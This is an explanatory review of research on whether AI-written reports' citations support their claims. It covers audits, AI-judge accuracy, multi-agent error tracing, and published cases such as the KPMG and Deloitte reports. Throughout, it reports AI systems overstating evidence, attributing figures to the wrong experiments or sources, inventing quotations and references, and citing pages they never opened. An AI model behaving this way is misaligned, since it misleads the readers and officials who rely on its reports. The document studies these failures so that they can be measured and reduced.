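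If a system found each of the six bad claims with a probability of 0.71, independently of the others, it would almost certainly flag at least one, but it would also have an 87% chance of missing at least one. That would be enough to warn a reviewer about the report, but not to ensure that every bad claim was corrected. Litvak did not measure false alarms, which take up reviewers' time. An AI reviewer would also need the cited sources, because the Marrowby paragraph contains no internal contradiction.

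A simulation of errors in a US food-assistance programme gives a reason to keep some ordinary checks even when an AI system flags likely errors. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI (2026)* compared reviewing only flagged cases with combining that review and ordinary review. When the AI flagged 60% of the errors it could detect, 17 jurisdictions reached the target by reviewing only flagged cases, and 25 reached it with the combination. When the AI flagged every error it could detect, the combination still did better, with 27 jurisdictions reaching the target compared with 21, because the AI could not detect some kinds of error. Benefit payments differ greatly from research reports, but reviewers of either can find an unflagged error only if they check some unflagged cases.

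Experts also check the claims that matter most. Suppose a decision to extend the cycle lane depends on five of the report's 60 claims, and these five are as likely to be supported as any others. If the report has six bad claims, there is a 42% chance that at least one is among the five. Checking all five removes that risk if the checks are accurate, whereas five random checks would probably miss most of the important claims. If all five pass, the official can rely on them for this decision, but the chance that the whole report is sound rises only to 63% from an initial 50%. A colleague who later quotes one of the other 55 claims would be relying on a claim that nobody has checked.

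## Audits of whether cited sources support the claims

The number of checks a reviewer needs depends on the share of a report's claims that are unsupported, which researchers estimate by auditing AI reports. They pair each claim with its citation, open the source and judge whether it supports the claim. Most now use another AI model to make that judgment. Published failure rates range from about one in ten claims to more than half. Much of the difference comes from how researchers pair claims with citations and what they accept as support.

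### Working links, failed claims

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, gave research questions to 14 AI models that could search the web. A program split each report into sentences and matched them to citations. The researchers then tested whether each link opened, and used an AI judge to assess whether the page was on the claim's topic and whether it supported the claim's facts, numbers and dates.

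| Model | Links that worked | Pages on topic | Claims that passed the fact check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99% | 96% | 77% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99% | 91% | 69% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98% | 92% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 84% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 81% | 49% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 94% | 48% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99% | 87% | 39% |

For all 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, over 94% of links worked and over 80% of pages were relevant, but only 39% to 77% of claims passed the fact check. A reviewer who only checked whether GPT-5.4's citations led to sensible pages would find almost nothing wrong. The three open-weight models, which anyone can download, mostly failed to produce a cited report.

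Onweller and colleagues also varied how many times two of the models could use their tools, mainly to search. Links and relevance stayed above 92%, but fewer claims passed the fact check:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 80% |
| 10 | 46% | 74% |
| 50 | 38% | 61% |
| 100 | 37% | 59% |
| 150 | 17% | 58% |

The average drop is 42 percentage points, but the models differed widely, and Opus 4.6 barely changed after 50 calls. The samples may also be small. The researchers don't say how many claims each percentage is based on. The figures for two calls match 11 out of 14 and 4 out of 5, though larger samples could also produce them. The researchers describe a set of 130 questions, but several success rates in their main results, such as 83.3%, are impossible with 130 questions and possible with 30.

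### How the rules move the rate

Onweller and colleagues assign a citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the same passage. The single citation in the Marrowby paragraph is therefore checked against four claims, and its source supports two of them. If the citation came after the second sentence instead, its source would support both claims before it, and the audit would leave out the last two sentences because no citation follows them. The score would rise from 50% to 100% without any change to the wording.

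Treating each citation as covering everything before it lowers the pass rate whenever sentences without citations have less support than those with them. If sources support 80% of the sentences with citations and 40% of an equal number without, the rate falls from 80% to 60%. Fetahu and colleagues tried a similar rule on Wikipedia articles written by people, and the cited source did not cover 28% of the text the rule assigned to it, although other sources may have. The rule probably causes some of the failures in AI reports too, but it is useful for measuring how often readers would be wrong if they interpreted citations this way.

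The audit also judges each citation separately. If a sentence claims two benefits of cycling and cites one source for each, both citations will probably fail, whereas Liu and colleagues would have counted both as precise.

The judge passes a claim if the source supports it or is consistent with it. It fails a claim if the source contradicts it, doesn't mention it, or leaves the judge uncertain. Counting a missing fact as a failure makes sense here, since a council review that doesn't mention injuries can't support a figure for them. Counting uncertainty as a failure is more debatable. If 54 claims in 100 passed and the judge was uncertain about ten others, leaving those ten out would raise the pass rate from 54% to 60%. Dead links matter less, since they would explain at most six percentage points for these 11 models even if every one counted as a failed claim.

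*CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a more lenient test. Its checker starts with the cited page, searches for other evidence if needed, and records what it could not settle. A claim can therefore pass because of evidence that a reader who relies on the citation would not see.

The relevance judge in *Cited but Not Verified* received at most 5,000 characters of each page, roughly 800 words. Onweller and colleagues mention no such limit for the fact check. If there was one, the check would have counted facts further down a long page as missing, making the pass rate too low, especially for claims that cite official reports. A page may also have changed between the model's reading and the fact check. Hirsch and colleagues avoided this problem by checking claims against the copies their systems had retrieved.

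These choices don't obviously explain why accuracy fell with more searching. They could if longer searches led the models to write more uncited sentences before each marker, or to cite longer pages, but the researchers report neither.

The audit in *InsightRAG* (2026), a paper on AI-written scientific surveys, classifies claims that overstate their source as "partially supported" and then counts that category as supported. A report could therefore overstate every source it cites and still get a perfect score.

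### Real papers that don't support the claim

*OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) shows how much this choice can change a result. Jeong gave three open-weight models biomedical questions that research has not settled and audited the 4,863 citations they produced. Only 0.7% pointed to a paper or trial that does not exist. In one answer, a model gave a roughly correct figure for the effectiveness of a Covid-19 vaccine and named the right trial, but the reference number it gave belonged to a study of eye disease that never mentions a vaccine.

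Of the citations to real works, 15.9% did not support the claim according to one AI judge, and 10.6% according to another. Many other citations supported only part of the claim. Jeong gives their share as 46.7% in one place and 28.1% in another. With the first judge's verdicts, the support rate is 84% if partial support counts. Otherwise, it is 37% or 56%, depending on which of the two figures is used.

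Jeong also found two bugs that had inflated the error rates. An early version of the audit treated temporary failures to reach the database as missing papers, which raised the apparent rate of fabrication more than tenfold. Another bug reduced about 11% of the claims to fragments of a reference, which the judge marked unsupported because they contained no claim to assess. An audit therefore needs to correctly identify the text a citation covers before it can judge whether the source supports it.

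Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *LegalCiteTrust*, go further in separating these failures. For each law or case cited in an AI report on Chinese law, they score whether it exists (*E*), whether the report describes it accurately (*F*), and whether it supports the claim beside it (*A*). A report with *N* citations gets the score

trust = (1/*N*) Σ *E*<sub>i</sub>*F*<sub>i</sub>*A*<sub>i</sub>

Because the three scores multiply, a real and accurately described case earns nothing if it has no bearing on the claim.

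The researchers then gave one model, Qwen3.6 Plus, different search tools. Adding a search of court cases to a search of statutes raised its score for supplying legal evidence from 0.34 to 0.49 but lowered its trust score from 0.80 to 0.74. The model cited 146 cases, compared with 4 without search tools. As in the audit by Onweller and colleagues, more searching gave the model more material that it could cite wrongly.

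Failure rates look much lower when researchers compare claims with everything a system retrieved. *CryptoAnalystBench* (Eswaran, Golev and colleagues, 2026) did this for answers about cryptocurrency. For each of the five models tested, fewer than 6% of claims had no basis in the retrieved material. The figure for GPT-5.2 was 1.6%, whereas 41% of the same model's claims failed the fact check in *Cited but Not Verified*. The two studies used different questions and judges, so the gap is only suggestive, but it is what one would expect if many failed claims have a basis in something the system retrieved and carry the wrong citation.

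### Current models and overstatement

These audits all tested models that developers have since replaced. Two studies from autumn 2026 tested newer models and looked at a subtler failure, in which a source supports only a weaker claim than the one in the report.

Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, extracted the main conclusions from reports by seven systems. For each conclusion, one AI agent searched all the documents the report cited for supporting evidence, and another searched them for evidence that limited or contradicted it. A judge then scored the conclusion from 1 (faithful to the evidence) to 5 (fundamentally misleading). The researchers treat 3 or more as a material overstatement and 4 or more as a severe one. These are the results for one of their four sets of questions:

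| System | Materially overstated | Severely overstated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Sol 5.6 | 27% | 2% |
| GPT Luna 5.6 | 29% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52% | 4% |
| QUEST | 55% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60% | 6% |
| DR Tulu | 61% | 7% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93% | 35% |

*The first column includes the severe cases.*

Some of these conclusions would pass if each citation were checked on its own. One report said that three techniques together would keep a very large AI model fast. The sources showed that each technique could save computation in particular settings, but none included a test of all three together. Other reports presented one experiment's result as a general rule, or described mixed evidence with words such as "definitively proves".

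In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) asked current models whether particular research questions had already been studied. Forty of the questions came from newly accepted conference papers that appeared after the models' training, and Zyskind kept those papers out of the search results. The models often cited an earlier paper as nearly answering the question. An independent check found that 34 of 43 such claims (79%) were wrong, because the cited paper differed from the question in several key parts. This rate covers only the strongest claims about earlier work, on questions that no earlier paper had answered, so it isn't an error rate for citations in general.

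The models usually detected these errors when they checked the cited paper separately, with the full text where it was available, rejecting 31 of the 34 wrong claims. On questions that Zyskind had made by altering published studies, they rejected 120 of 138 wrong claims and kept 230 of 245 correct ones. So the models could judge the sources, but did not use that ability when writing ordinary answers. GPT-6 Astra classified 98% of the 40 questions as unstudied when it had to answer yes or no, but only 8% of its ordinary answers stated this plainly. That share rose to 95% when the answers were built from the model's own separate checks.

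### Where the errors start

In a multi-agent system, an unsupported sentence could come from the agent that searched, the one that took notes or the one that wrote the report. Hirsch and colleagues distinguish four types of error by comparing what an agent wrote with what it had been given. The table applies them to an agent that writes about injuries in Marrowby.

| Error | What the agent received | What it wrote |
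|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Nothing about a 38% fall | Injuries fell by 38% |
| Uncited input reliance | A note of the 38% fall, with no source | Injuries fell by 38% |
| Uncited output | A note of the 38% fall, citing police records | The figure, with no citation |
| Insufficient citations | The 38% fall from police records and the cyclist counts from the council's review | Both facts in one sentence, citing only the review |

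An AI judge identifies the type in five steps:

1. Find every passage in the agent's input that supports the sentence. If together they don't fully support it, the sentence is a hallucination.
2. Work out which citations belong to each passage.
3. Remove the passages that have no citation. If the rest no longer support the sentence, the agent relied on uncited input.
4. Work out which citations belong to the sentence itself. If there are none, it is uncited output.
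5. Keep only the passages whose citations also appear with the sentence. If these no longer support it, its citations are insufficient.

To trace an error in a finished report, the researchers first ran this test on the agent that wrote it. If that agent had made no mistake, they tested the agent that supplied its material, and so on.

In AI-Q, a system from the chip company Nvidia, the researchers traced 84.7% of the final report's errors to the main agent, which assembles the report. About 30% of that agent's errors were hallucinations, and the rest were citation mistakes. Yet the main agent made mistakes in only 31% of the sentences sampled, compared with 71% for the agent that wrote its research notes.

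Part of the explanation may be that the tracing works backward and stops at the first faulty agent. If the note-taker invented a figure and the main agent then dropped the figure's citation, the main agent gets the blame. Many of the note-taker's mistakes may also never have reached the final report.

In TrajectoryKit, by contrast, which runs on a smaller model, 95% of the final report's errors were hallucinations. The main agent repeatedly attributed invented, precise statistics to sources that did not contain them, including the 38% figure in the Marrowby paragraph.

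Hirsch and colleagues tried two fixes on AI-Q, one at a time. One replaced the research notes with extracts from the original pages, and the other told the main agent not to use information without a citation.

| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% | 87.6% |
| Extracts in place of notes | 69.7% | 94.1% |
| Instruction to avoid uncited information | 69.6% | 91.0% |

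Each fix raised recall by about five points without lowering report quality. But the standard errors on the recall figures are between three and four points, so chance could account for the gains. The researchers did not test the fixes together.

Other errors arise because the system never opens the page it cites. Singha Roy and colleagues found that GPT Luna 5.6 opened only 19% of the pages it cited and worked mostly from search extracts, typically about 585 characters long. Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. When the researchers supplied the full documents and told the models to match their claims to the evidence, materially overstated conclusions fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet. Either change alone reduced them much less.

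Systems also misattribute real figures. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) examined research papers written by AI agents that had run their own experiments, so the sources were the files in which the agents recorded their results. Only 21 of 135 papers had passed an earlier integrity check, and people tended to describe such failures as fabrication. The researchers checked 256 numbers from 18 of the papers against the files. They excluded 45 that were settings rather than results, and found that 53 of the remaining 211 lacked support. Of these, 47 appeared in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. The other six were not in the files, though some may have been calculated without being saved. After adjusting for how they chose the sample, the researchers found that 81% of the unsupported numbers were misattributed.

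In one paper, the agent credited its new method with a score that belonged to the method it was meant to beat. In another, the only match in the files for a figure described as a multiplier was a line recording that a step had taken 1.57 seconds. The equivalent in Marrowby would be a 38% fall in injuries on some other road. A simple search of the files for the number missed most such errors, accepting between 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers.

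### Correct citations to unused sources

None of these audits of support can show whether a system got a claim from the source it cites. When Wallat and colleagues tested this by planting phrases from a model's answer in other documents, the result depended heavily on the kind of document. The 57% rate was for relevant documents the model had not previously cited. The rate was 55% for documents it had already cited for something else and 12% for random ones.

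The paper's abstract overstates the experiment's result when it reports that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness. The 57% is the share of planted documents that were cited under the most favourable conditions, not the share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful.

Research on the internal workings of models also suggests that a citation doesn't reliably show where a statement came from. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) summarises a study by van Dort and Heuss, who traced how one model produces its citations and found that adding a citation was separate from taking the statement from the cited passage.

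The unopened pages are another reason to doubt that newer systems' citations are faithful. Suppose Luna reads a 585-character extract and cites the page, and an auditor finds support for the claim much further down. The citation is correct, but that passage can't have influenced the answer unless the model learned it in training. Nobody has measured how often this happens. To do so, auditors would have to record where on the page the support was and compare that with what the system had read.

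### How well AI judges agree with people

Most of the rates in these audits depend on how accurate the AI judge is. Four of the studies compared their judge's answers with people's on questions close to whether a source supports a claim.

| Study | What they judged | Agreement between people | Agreement between judge and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hirsch and colleagues | Type of error in 50 sentences | κ = 0.71 | κ = 0.62 |
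| Alfaqeeh and colleagues | Whether a number came from the right result | κ = 0.96 | κ = 0.64 |
| Singha Roy and colleagues | Overstatement in 73 claims, on a five-point scale | Same score for 58% | Same score for 56% |
| Jeong | Whether a paper supports a claim | Not reported | κ = 0.29 and 0.51 |

Singha Roy and colleagues' judge agreed with a person about as often as two people agreed with each other, which was not very often. People agreed much better on where a number came from, partly because one annotator had corrected four labels that broke the written rules, but κ was 0.83 even before the corrections. Jeong's figures come from a small check by people who were not medical experts. Onweller and colleagues reviewed 50 to 100 of their judge's decisions by hand but give no agreement figure.

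Other published figures measure how well judges agree with people on the quality of reports, rather than on whether cited sources support the claims. The judge in *CompareDR* matched people's choices of the better overall report for 86% of pairs. Experts and the judge in *CryptoAnalystBench* agreed only weakly (κ between 0.35 and 0.42) on scores for qualities such as depth and relevance.

A judge's mistakes can distort a failure rate in either direction. Alfaqeeh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same evidence as their annotators. It accepted about 95% of the numbers that people had traced to the right result, but also 19 of the 53 that lacked support, all of them real numbers from the wrong place. It therefore caught 64% of the bad numbers and wrongly rejected 5% of the good ones. If a judge made mistakes at those rates everywhere, an audit would report

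failure rate = 0.64*t* + 0.05(1 − *t*)

where *t* is the true share of unsupported claims. If that share were 50%, the audit would report 35%, and if it were 30%, the audit would report 23%. If it were 10%, the audit would report 11%, which looks accurate, but about four in ten of the claims it rejected would be fine.

Some AI judges seem too strict. Singha Roy and colleagues' annotator agreed with about 62% of their judge's findings that a claim was materially overstated. In Jeong's spot check, people flagged fewer citations than the AI judges did.

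The rankings in these audits appear more reliable than the rates. Jeong's two judges disagreed about how many citations were wrong but agreed on which models were best and worst. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a second AI judge repeat the integrity check on 30 papers. It passed 12 and the original judge passed six, but both ranked the groups of developers in the same order.

Combining different kinds of checker also helps. Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that uses no AI model and approves a number only if the words around it match the labels on the recorded result. Of its 85 approvals, 78 were right. In a comparison on claims not used for tuning, the program and Claude both approved 52 numbers, and 51 of those joint approvals were right. However, the program approved only about a third of the good numbers. Most of the numbers it did not approve were good, so a reviewer should treat them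 as unchecked, not as wrong.

### Errors in human-written articles

Researchers also cite sources that don't support what they say. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, combined 46 studies that had checked about 32,000 quotations (statements credited to a source, whether or not word for word) in medical journals against the works they cited. They estimated that 16.9% of quotations were wrong and that 8.0% were seriously wrong, with no significant improvement in recent years.

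Jeong's audit is the closest match because it also covers medical literature. Its rates for citations that do not support their claims at all, which are roughly equivalent to serious errors, are 10.6% and 15.9%, somewhat higher than the 8.0% for journal articles. The gap is much wider if partial support also counts as an error, with an AI rate between 44% and 63%, compared with 16.9% for all errors in journal articles. But Jeong's judges read only titles and abstracts, which often lack the detail behind a claim, and they may have been stricter than the people who checked the journal articles.

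*Cited but Not Verified* reports failure rates of 23% to 61% for the leading models, but these rates compare poorly with those from audits of journal articles because the paper uses a rule to assign citations to earlier sentences. Reviewers of journal articles generally start from a statement that clearly belongs to a reference. A fair comparison would audit AI reports and human-written articles with the same judge and the same rule for deciding which sentences a citation covers.

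Peters and Chin-Yee provide more direct evidence on overstatement in a 2025 study described by Singha Roy and colleagues. They studied about 4,900 AI summaries of scientific texts and found that these were nearly five times as likely as human-written ones to generalise beyond the original. They tested older models, and summarising one text is simpler than writing a report from many.

Papers about citation accuracy contain the same kind of error. Kevin Wu and colleagues (2025) tested seven models and, according to *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, found that 50–90% of responses were not fully supported by the sources they cited. Eswaran and colleagues instead give this range as a share of citations. A single unsupported statement makes even a long response fail, so the share of responses that fail can be far higher than the share of citations that fail. For GPT-4o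 with web search, about 30% of statements lacked support.

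## Cases found in published work

Readers may act on published work, and someone could have checked it before it appeared. In the audits, by contrast, researchers chose the questions and nobody was going to rely on the answers.

### Wiki Education's 178 articles

Wiki Education trains new Wikipedia editors, most of them university students. Its *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* (2026) describes a staff review of participants' work. Staff used Pangram, a program for detecting AI-written text, to check all 3,078 new articles created through the organisation's programmes since 2022. Pangram flagged 178 of them, about 6%, none from before ChatGPT's release. About half the staff then spent a month in the summer of 2025 reviewing the flagged articles.

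Wiki Education expected to find fake sources, but only 7% of the articles (about 12) had any. More than two thirds failed verification, meaning they contained a plausible sentence cited to a real, relevant-looking source that did not contain the information. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence failed. Wiki Education also says that most of the edits it reverted had seemed acceptable at a quick look. When staff proposed deleting several articles they considered wholly hallucinated, other Wikipedia editors removed the proposals.

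The two-thirds figure counts articles, not claims, so it isn't comparable with the failure rates in the audits.

Staff read only flagged articles, which is the obvious objection to the review. They also knew the articles had been flagged, which could have made them stricter. In a Hacker News thread started by ColinWright (2026), the commenter crazygringo pointed out that claims missing from their cited sources have always been common on Wikipedia, and asked what the normal rate was. The review can't be used to estimate that rate because it had no comparison group of human-written articles. People writing in medical journals misquote their sources too, and students new to Wikipedia may well do worse.

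Another commenter in the thread suggested that many more articles might be AI-written, with Pangram catching only the bad ones. Pangram doesn't check articles against their sources, so it can't detect unverifiable articles directly. But a student who checks and rewrites a chatbot's draft probably ends up with text that is better supported and harder to detect. If so, the two-thirds figure applies to text that people pasted in with little change, and AI-assisted articles in general would be better supported.

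To settle this, staff would have to read a random sample of unflagged articles, and some from before 2022, without knowing which were which. The missing comparison group matters less when comparing how often sources were fabricated with how often real ones were misused, because both figures come from the same 178 articles. Misused real sources were nearly ten times as common as fabricated ones.

A follow-up six months later, Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026), gives no new failure rate but reports that verifiability is still a central concern. In March 2026, English Wikipedia's editors banned adding text from chatbots. Among Wiki Education's students, the share of added content that Pangram flags as AI-generated peaked in spring 2025 and has since fallen to just above 10%. Wiki Education has no good way to measure how much AI text Pangram misses, so some of that fall could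 come from students disguising it better.

Staff now treat a flag as a reason to check sources, not as proof that a student used AI. They remove the text from the live article and ask the student to quote the source paragraph for each claim. If the student can, the text can go back. The Marrowby paragraph would fail at its third sentence because the council's review has no paragraph about injuries.

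### KPMG's report on AI agents

In October 2025 the accounting and consulting firm KPMG published *Total Experience: Redefining Excellence in the Age of Agentic AI*, a report with case studies of companies using AI agents to serve customers. In June 2026 GPTZero, which sells tools for detecting AI text and bad citations, published an investigation of the report. *Chasing the Hallucinations* concludes that only five of the report's 45 citations accurately point to real sources. Another 28 seem to refer to a real source but have a reworded title, a wrong author or some other false detail, and 12 are too vague to trace.

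The investigators also judged whether the 33 sources they could identify supported the case studies, although they describe this check as selective. They published the two sets of verdicts separately. Matching them up citation by citation gives this table:

| GPTZero's verdict on the citation | Source supports the claim | Partly supports it | Does not support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate (5) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
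| Doubtful (12) | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Hallucinated (16) | 6 | 4 | 6 |

The numbers are small, but an accurate citation did not indicate that a claim was supported. Six of the 16 citations that GPTZero calls hallucinated lead to a source that supports the case study, compared with only one of the five accurate citations.

In a case study of the bank UBS, KPMG wrote that UBS "integrates AI agents across investment advisory, risk management and compliance monitoring". The cited article exists under the title KPMG gave and is about UBS using a Microsoft AI platform, so anyone who looked it up would have found the right bank and the right supplier. But according to GPTZero, the article describes nothing that an AI agent does. UBS told the *Financial Times* that the claims about it were "factually incorrect", International Accounting Bulletin reports.

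Other case studies had similar errors. KPMG credited the Austrian electricity company Verbund with using AI agents to run smart appliances, but the press release that best matches the citation is about a Swedish start-up that Verbund's investment arm was funding. The source that matches a claim about AI agents at a Japanese railway dates from 2019 and doesn't mention AI. The article cited for the Dutch telecoms company KPN uses "agents" to mean people. Swiss Federal Railways called KPMG's description of it "not accurate", and Transport for London called the description of it "misleading".

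Some of GPTZero's verdicts are debatable, and the company has a commercial interest in finding errors. It downgraded one source to partial support because a human researcher would be unlikely to choose such a poor source, a reason unrelated to whether the source supports the claim. It marked another as not supporting its case study because the footnote seemed to be two paragraphs late, so the source may well support earlier text. GPTZero also acknowledges that consulting firms cite selectively and that KPMG may have meant some footnotes to cover only certain claims in a case study, though readers of the KPMG report can't tell which ones.

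GPTZero suspects that nobody at KPMG checked the report's citations, claims or sources before publication, but this is a guess. KPMG said in a statement quoted in City AM's *KPMG report on AI found riddled with AI hallucinations* that it had removed the report, was reviewing how it came to be published, and expects its staff to check AI content and sources. By then several trade publications and a Czech newspaper had covered the report, and GPTZero found ChatGPT and Gemini citing it.

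### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

The Deloitte case is better documented because the Australian government has released much of the correspondence. In December 2024 the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte to review the system it uses to enforce the obligations of people on unemployment benefits. The contract was worth A$440,000. The final report is dated 4 July 2025.

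Three days before that, an official at the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations sent Deloitte a list of 12 "initial formatting issues" with the footnotes and references. Nine were about broken links and three about page numbers. In three of the footnotes, the link led to a "page not found" error, which can be a sign of an invented source, but the official listed these links no differently from the ones with a stray space in the address. Somebody had clicked through the footnotes without discovering that some of the cited works did not exist. The official was checking formatting, though, so this isn't evidence that a review of the content failed.

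Newsday (2025) reports that Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at Sydney University, alerted the media. On 22 August, the *Australian Financial Review* published its first article, "Academics raise alarm over suspected AI use in Deloitte report", which Deloitte cites in a letter to the Department of Finance. A journalist's enquiry that day, included in papers released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, listed two books attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford. Crawford had confirmed that neither existed, though she had written blog posts with similar titles and a book on the rule of law. The enquiry also listed an article attributed to another academic that could not be found.

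In the enquiry's next example, Deloitte misused a real source. It cited an article by the welfare-law scholar Terry Carney under the wrong title, and used it to justify "defining core architectural principles" for the system. According to the enquiry, the article argues against excessive conditions on benefits. A search would have revealed the wrong title, but finding the misuse required somebody who knew what the article was about.

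Five days later, the same newspaper asked about a court case Deloitte had cited, *Amato v Commonwealth*. The case and its judge, Justice Davies, are real, though Deloitte misspelled the judge's name. Deloitte attributed two sentences to paragraphs 25 and 26 of the judge's orders, but the orders contain neither those sentences nor those paragraphs. Deloitte also attributed a genuine quotation from paragraph 9 to paragraph 30, and in three places gave the case number of an unrelated migration case.

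In a letter to the Department of Finance, Deloitte said staff had used generative AI to summarise a legal case and to complete and format citations, and that this had probably contributed to the errors. The employment department replied that Deloitte had never told it about this, and asked it to repay the final instalment of A$97,587.11. In October Deloitte (2025) apologised and accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed".

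The clean-up concentrated on whether the sources existed. The department released a spreadsheet that marks each reference "Accurate" or "Review required". It has columns for notes, a link and Deloitte's proposed correction, but none for the claim the reference was meant to support. The notes are mostly about missing works, misspelled names and wrong dates. For the Carney article, the note is "Unable to locate article", and Deloitte's correction supplies the real title. With that title, the reference would pass this check whether or not the article supports the text.

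Deloitte suggested replacing the missing article on social security with another by the same academic, about the structure of the Australian information commissioner's office. This resembles post-rationalization in an AI system, except that people, rather than the system, were finding a source for text already written. The new source may be a good one, but Deloitte's letter of 26 September describes corrections to the references, a revised summary of the Amato case, and edits to grammar and structure, with no change to the findings or recommendations.

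Deloitte described the review behind those corrections as comprehensive and independent. But the department replaced the September version with another corrected one on 3 February 2026, according to its page for the *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

### Quotations from people who never said them

Peter Vandermeersch, a former editor-in-chief of the Dutch newspaper *NRC*, was a fellow on journalism and society at the media company Mediahuis by early 2026, and wrote a newsletter. In one post, he described a *Columbia Journalism Review* (CJR) series about the future of journalism and quoted eight commentators, academics and journalists. The people and the series were real, but the series didn't contain the quotations.

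Menno van den Bos, a Dutch freelance journalist, became suspicious of quotations in Vandermeersch's newsletter, searched for them and couldn't find them anywhere. He then contacted the Columbia Journalism Review, where one of the people misquoted tells the story in *Did I Really Say That?* (2026). Van den Bos found AI-generated or otherwise fabricated quotations in 15 of the newsletter's 53 posts, and Mediahuis suspended Vandermeersch.

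Vandermeersch explained that he had summarised reports with AI tools and "worked from those summaries, trusting they were accurate". He said that he should have presented the words as paraphrases. If his account is right, he is one of the few documented examples of somebody making the Marrowby planner's mistake. His account doesn't show whether he misread the summaries, misremembered them later, or copied false quotations that the summaries had already attributed to named people. The journalist he misquoted rejects the description of the words as a paraphrase, because she had never said anything of the kind.

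Quotation marks made these errors easier to catch because readers can search for an exact quotation and its supposed speaker can deny it. If Vandermeersch had paraphrased, van den Bos would have had no exact wording to search for, and the people named might have wondered whether they had once said something similar. Even with exact wording, the misquoted journalist spent many minutes looking for the quotation attributed to her. Google's AI Overviews directed her to someone else's speech, which quoted her on a different subject.

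### News assistants

For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries grade about 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news. Of these answers, 31% had a significant sourcing problem, such as a missing, misleading or incorrect attribution, and 20% had a major accuracy problem. Gemini had sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with under 25% for each of the others.

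The sourcing category combines answers that gave no source with answers that gave the wrong one, so the 31% doesn't measure how often sources were misused. Developers have also replaced all the models tested. But the graders checked every answer in the sample, whereas the KPMG, Deloitte and Vandermeersch cases became public because someone happened to notice a problem.

### Non-existent references in scientific papers

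The largest study of published work counts only fabricated sources. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, extracted 111 million references from 2.5 million papers on preprint servers (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and in PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. They looked up each title in two large databases, used an AI model to set aside references to non-academic works, and searched Google Scholar for the rest.

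A title that can't be found isn't necessarily invented, since it may be garbled or come from an obscure journal. The researchers therefore didn't try to classify individual references. They measured how common unmatched titles were before ChatGPT and treated only the later increase as hallucination:

hallucinated share = unmatched share now − unmatched share before ChatGPT

By August 2025, hallucinated references made up 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central. If the trend continued through December, these collections would have gained 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025. The researchers consider this a lower bound because their method allows for differences in spelling and formatting and checks only whether the title exists.

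Most of the affected papers had a few invented references among many real ones, so checking a handful at random would usually miss the invented ones. The invented references also gain credibility from real researchers' names, as Deloitte's did from Crawford's. When their listed authors matched real researchers, those researchers had published 68.8% more than those listed on comparable genuine references.

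Moderators and reviewers removed few of the non-existent references. Zhao, Wang and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of those in arXiv submissions got past its moderators, who don't systematically check reference lists. They also followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references into journals, and found that 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained in the published versions. In January, Fortune (2026) reported that GPTZero had found invented citations in at least 53 papers at NeurIPS, a leading conference, and that three or more reviewers had read each paper.

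A title search, which takes little effort and can be automated, would have caught all of these references. If reviewers let most of them through, they probably don't catch many claims that can be checked only by reading the source. The researchers describe the misuse of real citations as more common and harder to detect, but they didn't measure it.

### What public cases leave out

Public cases probably overrepresent fabricated sources relative to misused ones because of a selection effect. A search can show that a source doesn't exist, but someone has to read a real source to find that it was misused.

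Suppose *F* documents contain a fabricated source and *M* contain a misused real one, and that the chances of somebody exposing these problems are *f* and *m*. Then

exposed misuse / exposed fabrication = (*M* / *F*) × (*m* / *f*)

Wiki Education's staff found about 12 articles with fabricated sources and at least 119 with misused ones. If outsiders had a 50% chance of exposing each fabrication and a 5% chance of exposing each misuse (both invented figures), roughly six cases of each would become public. The two problems would then look equally common, even though misuse was about ten times as common.

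Wiki Education's figures largely avoid this effect because staff chose articles by their prose, not their references, and then read the sources. The KPMG and Deloitte cases are subject to it, since strange or missing references drew attention first and people found the misused sources only when they looked further. If all 45 references in the KPMG report had been correct, the report might still be on the company's website with the same false case studies.

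Misuse can be exposed in a way that fabrication often can't, because the people and organisations described may recognise that a claim about them is wrong. UBS, for example, knew what it had and hadn't done with AI agents. But in the published accounts the bank responded only after a newspaper asked, and a local council may never see a consultant's report that misstates its injury figures.

Reference checkers could make the selection effect stronger. If consulting firms and journals check every cited title against a database before publication, fabricated sources should become rare. Investigators would then lose the clue that led them to the misused sources at KPMG and Deloitte, and fewer cases could become public even if misuse stayed as common.

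## Ways to mark which words come from which source

A different report format could have shown the planner that the council's review doesn't mention injuries. *Provenance markup* is visible or machine-readable marking that links particular words in a report to passages in a source, or shows that the system used no source for them.

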